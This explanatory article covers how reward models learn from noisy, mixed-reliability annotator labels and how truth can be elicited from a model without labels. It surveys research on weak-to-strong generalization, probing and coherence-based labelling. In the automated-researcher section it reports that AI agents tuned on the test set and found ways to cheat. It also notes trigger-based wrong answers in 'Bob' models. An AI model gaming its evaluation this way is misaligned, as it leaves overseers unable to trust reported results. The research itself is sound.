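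Actual projects mix these roles. The designers of OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained on human judgements, were by their own account aiming to match their own preferences, and they screened applicants by agreement with their own labels. That is extension, which lets designers overrule any annotator. But their instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standard applied, and Coyne suspects that such instructions yield a mix of guesses about company policy, factual judgements and personal opinions. An engineer who estimates reliability from such labels will partly be measuring which annotators read the instructions in the usual way.

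Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions and handling each according to its role. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires factual evidence. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is largely up to its designers. A question's role doesn't depend only on whether its subject is fact or opinion. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would have annotators with authority decide whether a chatbot should take a position on it or decline to answer, because declining affects democratic legitimacy.

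The company with the Suez Canal question asked its annotators which answer was more accurate, so their labels are evidence about facts, and the engineer may discount unreliable annotators when judging accuracy. If the same ten people later judge the chatbot's tone, a low score on dates is no reason to give their votes less weight.

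## What ordinary fine-tuning does with mixed labels

The engineer's simplest option is to train the reward model on all 10,000 labels in the original file and ignore where they came from. If the pretrained model already represents the difference between a true answer and a false one, fine-tuning only has to connect the score to that difference, and labels that are right 70.5% of the time might be enough to do that. The reward model would then be more accurate than the labels, and the engineer wouldn't need to find the experts.

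Alternatively, the reward model may learn to predict what these ten people choose, including their mistakes. The loss encourages this because it measures only agreement with the recorded choices. The two outcomes look different only on questions that most annotators get wrong.

### When copying the annotators lowers the loss

What the reward model learns depends on the kind of mistakes in the file. Suppose each of the seven non-experts knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest, which makes them right 60% of the time. Nothing in a question or its answers predicts which way a guess will go, so the reward model can't learn to imitate the guesses. The best it can do is score true answers 0.9 points higher, as calculated earlier.

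Suppose the non-experts choose the longer answer whenever they don't know. If the true answer is longer in half the pairs, they are still right 60% of the time, and the file still contains about 7,050 correct labels. But nearly all the errors now fall on pairs where the true answer is shorter, and on those pairs the wrong labels outnumber the right ones.

| What non-experts do when unsure | Labels correct, true answer longer | Labels correct, true answer shorter | Points for truth | Points for length |
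|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 70.5% | 70.5% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Choose the longer answer | 98.5% | 42.5% | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The last two columns give the scores that best fit the labels if the reward model can detect only truth and length. From the second file, it learns both the truth and the annotators' habit of preferring length. Length affects the score slightly more than truth does, so a long falsehood scores 0.3 points higher than a short truth. A reward model that could learn only one of the two would get a lower loss from length (0.53 per pair) than from truth (0.61).

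More experts would help, but more labels from the same ten people would not. With four experts and six non-experts, a long falsehood and a short truth would tie, and with five of each, the truth would win.

Unlimited training on unlimited data would produce these scores. Real fine-tuning stops much earlier, so its results also depend on which pattern the model learns first.

### Students more accurate than their supervisor

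Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of human annotators. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance. They use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where the strong model ends up more accurate than its weak supervisor.

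They measure it by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels did no harm. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate model. In one side experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, supervised two stronger vision models. The first reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The second reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

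The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, students almost always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. The PGR was much lower on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Burns and colleagues leave the reason for this difference as an open question. The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were also human preferences, so the PGR there measures how well the student recovered those preferences, not factual truth.

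The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right will agree with it on exactly 70% of questions, and a student with independent errors will agree less often. Agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the student and supervisor must have shared some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

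That last result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human annotators. Little in a language model's training teaches it what errors a smaller model makes, but the training data includes an enormous amount of text by people, including their misconceptions, so human errors may be much easier for it to predict. To see what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

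The kind of error mattered even when the error rate stayed the same. For each dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. In one set they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped the labels of the longest prompts. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training. When the flips were on the longest prompts, it learned the errors quickly. The weak model's own errors fell in between, and the student improved for a while before learning them.

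One of their smaller experiments is closer to the engineer's file. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's hidden states for a set of science questions, and gave the supervisor only some of the features that the student could use. The student could therefore reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They then added random errors to the supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. Fine-tuning had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. In a file from ten annotators, it would probably average out the experts' occasional slips and the non-experts' guesses, but not a preference for long answers shared by seven of the ten.

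Long training can make the student less accurate. On the ChatGPT comparisons, students much stronger than their supervisor improved at first, then got worse well before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on these comparisons and about 0.15 on the language tasks. Finding that peak requires correct labels, which a trusted set could provide. The student's agreement with the training labels is a poor substitute.

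A model that copies errors may still be useful. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train simple classifiers on a model's hidden states, before and after fine-tuning the model on weak labels. The classifier was right 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 78% after, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the hidden states, and the second classifier was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers.

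### Learning to trust a marked source

All these students had a single supervisor. With ten annotators of uneven skill, a model might average out random errors and also learn which annotators to trust.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to infer which sources are reliable. They took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced each person's name with an alias, a meaningless string such as "xyz". For example, one question became "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".

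The training data also contained definitions, which stated who an alias stood for. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that marked its source. One tag always came before true definitions, such as one identifying xyz as Cleopatra, which fits the answer "Queen". The other always came before false definitions, such as one identifying abc as Socrates when the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were separate training documents, so the model never saw a definition next to questions about the same alias.

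In the first stage of training, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and definitions about 70% of the people. In the second stage, they trained it on definitions of new aliases for other people, with no questions. These definitions were all true, whichever tag they carried, so the tags differed only in how they had been used in the first stage. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

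The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with fresh aliases and tags. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when it answered questions. The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

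The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag came before true definitions half of the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on definitions that fitted the questions about the same alias. The more informative the tags became, the more the model favored definitions with the good tag over those with the bad one. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag 5%, the model used false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, so the tag outweighed the evidence from the questions about that alias. This would be a mixed blessing for an engineer, because an expert's rare mistakes would do more damage.

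The effect was stronger in larger models. It first became noticeable in a Pythia model with one billion parameters, and also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with seven billion. It may well be stronger in the far larger models developers now train, but this experiment can't show that.

Some of the results don't fit a simple explanation based on trust. The researchers included a third tag that the model first saw in the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. The first stage may have taught the model to distrust the bad source more than to trust the good one. On the same direct question, the effect disappeared when the person's name came before the alias.

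The cause is uncertain too. One hypothesis concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. After the first stage, the gradient from a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradient from the matching questions, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. The effect weakened with larger training batches, as this hypothesis predicts, but so did the model's general performance.

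The most important difference from the engineer's problem is that every definition carried a visible mark of its source, which a pooled file lacks. Models that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt also rely on such a mark.

The model still favoured true definitions when the tags carried no information, which is the condition closest to a pooled file. But it could compare each definition with five training questions about the same alias. The engineer has one label per pair, so the model can check a label only against what it learned in pretraining and from other labels on related facts.

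With linked labels, the engineer could supply the mark by adding each annotator's code to the prompt. The contrast in reliability would still be weaker than in Krasheninnikov's main test, which compared a source that was always right with one that was always wrong. Even the engineer's non-experts are right more than half the time.

### Recognizing truthful sources without names

Much of the text in pretraining data doesn't name its source either, yet models seem to learn something about which statements are true. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose the persona hypothesis to explain this. Truthful sources tend to resemble each other, as the BBC and the *New York Times* do in sharing a formal style and agreeing on many facts. A model can therefore group such sources into a "truthful persona" and use the group's features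 to recognize truthful text on a new topic, even when it doesn't know who wrote it.

The first experiment tested whether a model picks up a persona from a question before it answers. It used Alpaca, an early chatbot, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract popular misconceptions. A simple classifier, given Alpaca's hidden states at the end of a question, could predict somewhat better than chance whether the coming answer would be true. It did so on five of the six largest topics, so it was not just learning which topics Alpaca was bad at.

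In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and evaluated it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before training and 58% afterwards. Training on false answers to the same questions lowered this to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia, which rarely involves misconceptions, did not make the model more truthful. Using 20% of the questions worked as well as using 80%, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly selected a persona the model already had.

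"No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model can improve its score by learning to say it. The evidence from outside TruthfulQA is weaker. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, truthful training raised the score from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

For a third test, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch on equations generated by artificial sources, which let them control all the data. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, two sources were nearly always right about all four operators and a third was nearly always wrong. In the other, each of the three sources was right about two operators, with little overlap between sources.

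The model also saw a new source that was right about three operators, and the researchers tested what it predicted that source would write for the fourth. In the first version, the model predicted true answers. In the second, it predicted false ones, because the source most similar to the new one was wrong about that operator. The model therefore extended a source's record to a new topic based on similar sources. The engineer's plan to trust annotators beyond the questions the model can answer also extends their records to new topics, and in the second version a good record on three operators did not carry over to the fourth.

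Personas help less with preference pairs than with ordinary text. An ordinary document carries traces of its source because the source chose the words, but the chatbot wrote both answers in a preference pair, so the file contains none of the experts' style.

The question itself could still indicate which kind of annotator labeled it. If the company sent all the medical questions to the experts, a reward model could learn that labels on medical questions follow the truth and labels on other questions follow length. If the company assigned questions at random, the model doesn't have that clue either.

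Fine-tuning could also succeed without distinguishing the annotators. If most labels favour answers that fit the truthful persona, the model might learn to score answers by how well they fit that persona and treat the other labels as noise. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning results make this plausible, but their training answers were either all true or all false, whereas the engineer's labels are about 70% correct.

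None of these experiments tests pooled labels from annotators of different reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked every source with a tag, Joshi and colleagues marked their artificial sources with a symbol, and Burns and colleagues used one supervisor at a time. A direct test would mix labels from annotators of known reliability without showing the model who gave each label. Until someone runs that test on the model and data in question, the better guide is the evidence on error types, which suggests that fine-tuning will work despite scattered mistakes but will reproduce predictable ones.

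### Correct labels and the wrong lesson

Removing every wrong label would not guarantee a truthful reward model. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 94% of the labels, so annotator error can't explain much of what they found.

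Many of the results looked excellent. For example, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. This could suggest that the model had learned to recognize correct answers in general.

Other tests suggested a different explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on general instructions and exam questions, then gave it pairs of answers in which the correct one sounded less natural. The model preferred answers that repeated common misconceptions. It also preferred the disobedient answer when a prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying an instruction, and the right answer when an instruction asked for a wrong one.

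A cruder rule predicted the reward model's choices quite well. The rule picks the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more probable as text according to the original model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, slightly more often than it chose the answer that followed the instruction (66%).

Clymer and colleagues doubt that the reward model was simply measuring probability. If it were, it should have relied on the rule more when the rule had worked well in training, but this tendency was weak. They suggest instead that fine-tuning may pick out features common in pretraining text, such as sounding helpful or agreeable, though they say their evidence for this is weak.

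A reward model of this kind might prefer the fluent but false Suez Canal answer even after training on only the experts' labels, and the engineer would then blame the annotators for a fault in the model.

These results seem to conflict with the persona experiments, where a little truthful fine-tuning carried over to unrelated questions. The training data may explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues trained on questions whose popular answers are false, so their model could not do well by repeating what people usually say. Clymer and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions, where the correct answer is usually also the more probable text, so a model could do well without distinguishing correct answers from probable ones. The studies also differed in that the first trained a chatbot to write answers and the second trained reward models to judge them. If the training data does explain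 the difference, the most valuable rows in the engineer's file are those where the false answer sounds better but the label is correct. Experts probably supplied a large share of those labels.

The models in these tests date from 2023 and have at most 30 billion parameters. The larger ones did no better than the smaller ones on the misleading tests, and they shared more of their mistakes with the probability rule. It is uncertain how far this applies to the much stronger models that developers use now.

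### Closing the gap with other methods

Ordinary fine-tuning recovers little of the gap in reward modelling, but that doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. Burns and colleagues got better results on their language tasks by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For the ChatGPT comparisons, training the student first on the text of the answers, ignoring which one people preferred, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

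In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods, including plain training on the weak labels, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

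That figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. They also found several ways to cheat. Results on data the agents had not used are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

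Several of the successful methods used the strong model's judgement to decide which labels to believe. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles the Dawid-Skene method with the strong model in place of the other annotators. It estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It then calculates the probability that each label is correct, trains the student on those probabilities, and repeats the estimate with the student's improved predictions. There was only one supervisor, so the method estimated where the labels were unreliable but could not compare annotators.

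The researchers also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with data about which answers people found helpful. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. They attribute the failure to the model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they asked for these preferences in the wrong way, because they had the model choose A or B in a single word without reasoning first.

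## Getting an estimate of the truth from the model

The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that how an engineer asks for a model's judgement may determine whether it is useful. Some methods put the question in words, and others read the model's hidden states. In every case, the estimate must come from a copy of the model that has not been trained on the labels under examination.

The file in which non-experts choose the longer answer whenever they are unsure shows why. A reward model trained on it that can detect only truth and length will pick the longer answer in every pair. If the engineer then used that model to check the annotators, they would be checked against a standard learned from their own labels, and the non-experts would agree with it on 90% of pairs and the experts on 50%. Training on nine tenths of the labels and checking the remaining tenth would stop the model from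 memorizing the labels it is used to check, but it would still learn to prefer long answers, because that habit is present throughout the labels.

With a private file, the engineer only has to keep the original weights. A commercial chat model is harder to deal with because its developer has already trained it on other people's judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels for Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses. A Llama model reached 65.2% accuracy when trained on GPT-4o's labels, 65.5% when trained on crowdworkers' labels, and 68.0% when trained on labels from a Llama model with no chat training. They suggest that the human data used to train chat models may limit how well those models judge. The improvement is under three points, so this is only weak evidence, but it is one reason why much of the research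 uses pretrained models without chat training.

### Asking the model directly

The least demanding method needs no checked answers and no access to hidden states. The engineer writes a prompt containing the question, the two answers and the claim that the first is more correct, and ends it with "I think this claim is". The score is the log probability of "True" as the next word minus that of "False". Each pair of answers takes one pass through the model.

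Models often favour one answer word whatever the question. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) corrected for this by moving the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. This raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2% across five models and ten datasets. The correction suits the engineer's file because the company shuffled the answers, so the first one should be better about half the time. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging would also cancel a preference for whichever answer comes first, but it would take twice as many queries.

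A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Wen and colleagues gave pretrained Llama 3.1 models a carefully designed prompt and got 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, where the task was to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct. Guessing would give about 50%. A stray space at the end of the prompt may partly explain the low scores. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that Llama predicts a number rather than a word after a trailing space, and that deleting the space improved the results.

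They also found that putting four randomly labelled examples at the start of the prompt raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

In bootstrapped prompting, the engineer has the model label some items without examples, uses those labels as examples in the next round of prompts, and repeats. Two rounds were usually enough. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61% with random examples and about 68% with correct ones. Bootstrapping closed much of that gap without any correct labels.

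### Probes trained on easy questions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. To train one, an engineer collects questions with independently checked answers, runs each through the model, records the hidden state at the last word in one layer, and fits the weights so that true items score higher than false ones. The model doesn't change. Training takes little computation beyond those runs, and scoring each new item takes one or two more. Checking the answers takes the most effort, and people can usually check only the easy questions without much work. The method, known as easy-to-hard generalization, therefore depends on the probe still working on questions harder than those it was trained on.

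Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models deliberately trained to make mistakes. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he approves 12 + 45 = 67 and rejects 57. When classifying reviews as positive or negative, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. Bob is therefore more like an annotator who makes systematic errors than one who guesses.

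The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to match Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained to match Alice's.

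Early layers carried little information about the answer. Middle layers carried the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer whose AUROC on held-out easy questions exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. This rule needs no labels from the hard questions.

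The best probe used contrast pairs, which are two copies of the same prompt that end in opposite answers. It recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment and on which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. It did worse than the probe trained to follow Bob on regional capitals and book authors, but the recovery figures for those two subjects are mostly noise because the probes trained to follow Bob and Alice scored almost the same on them. The average recovery across methods rose with the capability of the underlying model.

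This is good evidence for the engineer that training a model to repeat human mistakes need not erase what it knows. But the test was favourable, because half of the training taught the models the right answers under Alice's name, which kept their knowledge in use. A model trained on the engineer's pooled labels would have no equivalent of Alice, so the untouched copy remains the safer source.

### Contrast-consistent search

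Burns and colleagues devised contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe without checked answers. It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For a preference pair, the engineer can write one statement, $x^+$, that the first answer is more accurate, and another, $x^-$, that the second is.

The model reads both statements, and the engineer records a hidden state for each. The most obvious difference between the two states is simply which answer the statement names. To remove it, the engineer subtracts the average of all the $x^+$ states from each $x^+$ state, and does the same for $x^-$. A linear probe then turns each adjusted state into a probability, $p^+$ or $p^-$, and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

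$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, so it penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The estimated probability that the first answer is better is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$.

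The method needs two passes through the model per question and a few seconds of training. Burns and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. Their training sets had at most 600 questions. Across the same five models, average accuracy was 71.2%, four points above the corrected prompts but well below the 83.7% that probes reached with correct labels. Principal component analysis (PCA), an even simpler method that takes the direction along which the paired states differ most, reached 70.1%.

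The probe's main attraction was that it could work even when the model's answers were misleading. When a series of wrongly answered questions came before the real one, UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers caution that the prefix may have hurt the prompted answers simply because it was unusual.

Neither the loss nor agreement among annotators shows which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction scored better on the test set. The engineer instead needs a few checked pairs to choose the direction. If a probe is right 80% of the time, the majority result on nine checked pairs will give the correct direction about 98% of the time.

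A deeper problem is that other properties besides truth have this structure. For example, exactly one of the two statements names the longer answer, so a probe that detected length would have a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed such failures, including probes that tracked whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar pairs and adjusting each group separately, to remove such features along with the wording.

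Even without such traps, the method did poorly on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on everything, which one would expect to suit an unsupervised method better. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one model, the method's recovery fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's fell only from 87% to 83%. In the method's favour, its performance on easy questions predicted its performance on Bob's hard ones quite well, so a probe that does well on checked items is less likely to do poorly on unchecked ones.

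Wen and colleagues tried using such a probe as a reward model, having it pick the better of the two responses in each Alpaca pair. Even at the best layer and with the more favourable direction, it was right only 53% of the time, so a chatbot trained against it would be rewarded almost at random. The same method reached 67% on GSM8K and 63% on TruthfulQA, so it may work better for correctness than for general helpfulness.

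### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together. Suppose a prompt lists fifty history questions with the correct date marked for each. A model that has learned the dates will predict that the next marked date is also correct, but it couldn't predict the next mark if the marks were random. So a model can predict labels from one another more easily when they follow a concept it already has.

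The inputs are a pretrained model, unlabelled items and a rule about which labels contradict each other. For a set of labels $D$, the researchers measure mutual predictability by hiding each label $y_i$ in turn and asking how probable the model finds it given all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Marking everything "True" would also be very predictable. The researchers therefore subtract the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as a case where A beats B and B also beats A. The quantity to maximize is

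$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

They start with $\alpha$ at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search gets stuck. Without the contradiction rule, the labels on Alpaca almost always collapsed into a single repeated answer.

No computer could try every possible set of labels, so the method searches step by step. It begins with eight randomly labelled items. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and recalculates $U$. It keeps the change if $U$ rises and sometimes even if $U$ falls, with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on. With the published settings, it accepts a fall of 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Accepting falls early on helps the search escape from bad starting labels, since it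 can return to an item and relabel it.

The researchers then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The last column gives the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same tasks.

| Task | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | Internal coherence | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
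| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca pairs | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The Alpaca row most resembles the engineer's problem. Each training label came from one crowdworker, and the test answers were majority votes of four people. A model that had seen no human labels matched those majorities slightly better than a model trained on the crowdworkers' labels. But the 68% figure measures agreement with the majority, not how often the majority was right.

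Another task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five recruited annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method was right about 80%.

The models learned considerably more from the coherent labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors, so they were not simply tolerant of wrong labels. The researchers suspect that the coherent labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task better. If so, the remaining errors are ones the model already makes consistently, which is another warning for an engineer who wants an independent check on annotators.

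The researchers also scaled the method up to train a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model on 5,000 pairs. An assistant trained against this reward model did as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels. It was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The human-supervised reward model was still more accurate on average, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to chance. Good human labels evidently contained information the model didn't already have.

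The method can't reveal a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by counting poems as better if they mentioned the sun. When they asked the model only which poem was better, the method did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats a pretrained model as the best available starting assumption about how data is distributed, and argues that preferring coherent behaviour guards against overfitting to a few labels. This is a theoretical reason to use coherence as a default, but a widespread misconception can also be coherent.

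### The cost of coherence and a cheaper substitute

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results. Using the published code and settings, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy reached 65% and then fell gradually to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to measure accuracy against. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

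They also think that leakage inflated the TruthfulQA score. The contradiction rule linked answers that shared the same true label, so if the model recognized one linked answer as obviously false, the rule revealed that the others were false too.

The search also takes a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues report only two to four steps per item, but each step rescores every label so far, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end graphics processors. The engineer's 10,000 pairs would take about 1,500 times as many passes. Wen and colleagues' larger experiments avoided this by splitting the items into groups and relabelling each group with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the other groups' labels. This follows the rule about untouched copies, since all of those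 labels come from the model.

Bootstrapped prompting uses fewer resources and came close to the published results on several tasks, labelling 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. But its advantage over human labels shrank with more data. With over ten times as many training items, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while most of the label-free methods gained nothing or fell to 50–55%.

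### Three ways to mislead the estimate

Most of these results come from datasets where half the items are true, every item has an answer, and nothing in the text stands out more than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes these conditions one at a time. Its experiments use Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which judge each item without reasoning first.

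Canavan and colleagues began with features that have nothing to do with truth. They gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and added a line saying that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the verb tense changed. They suggest that the professor's opinion was more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

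Stating the question clearly didn't solve the problem. On LIAR, a collection of political statements checked by journalists, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning. On a set of news-site comments, the prompt asked which ones were sexually explicit, but most methods followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

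They then varied the mix of true and false items in the training data. Probes trained only on wrong GSM8K solutions surprisingly did about as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions. A more realistic task was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on a separate set of simple number comparisons, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one, where contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

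| Method | Sorted political statements by | Sorted comments by | AUROC on commands, 99–100% safe training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | Political leaning | The feature requested | 0.75 at most |
| Contrast-consistent search | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | 0.75 at most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | 0.87 (70B), 0.67 (8B) |
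| Ensemble of PCA probes | Factual correctness | Toxicity at least as much | 0.75 at most |

Finally, they mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and the political claims in between. The researchers measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the maths. This share would be 50% if the scores for both kinds of item were spread alike, and close to 100% if the political scores all sat in the middle. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Contrast-consistent search had partly learned to tell maths from politics. The summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also reports that bootstrapped prompting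 ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

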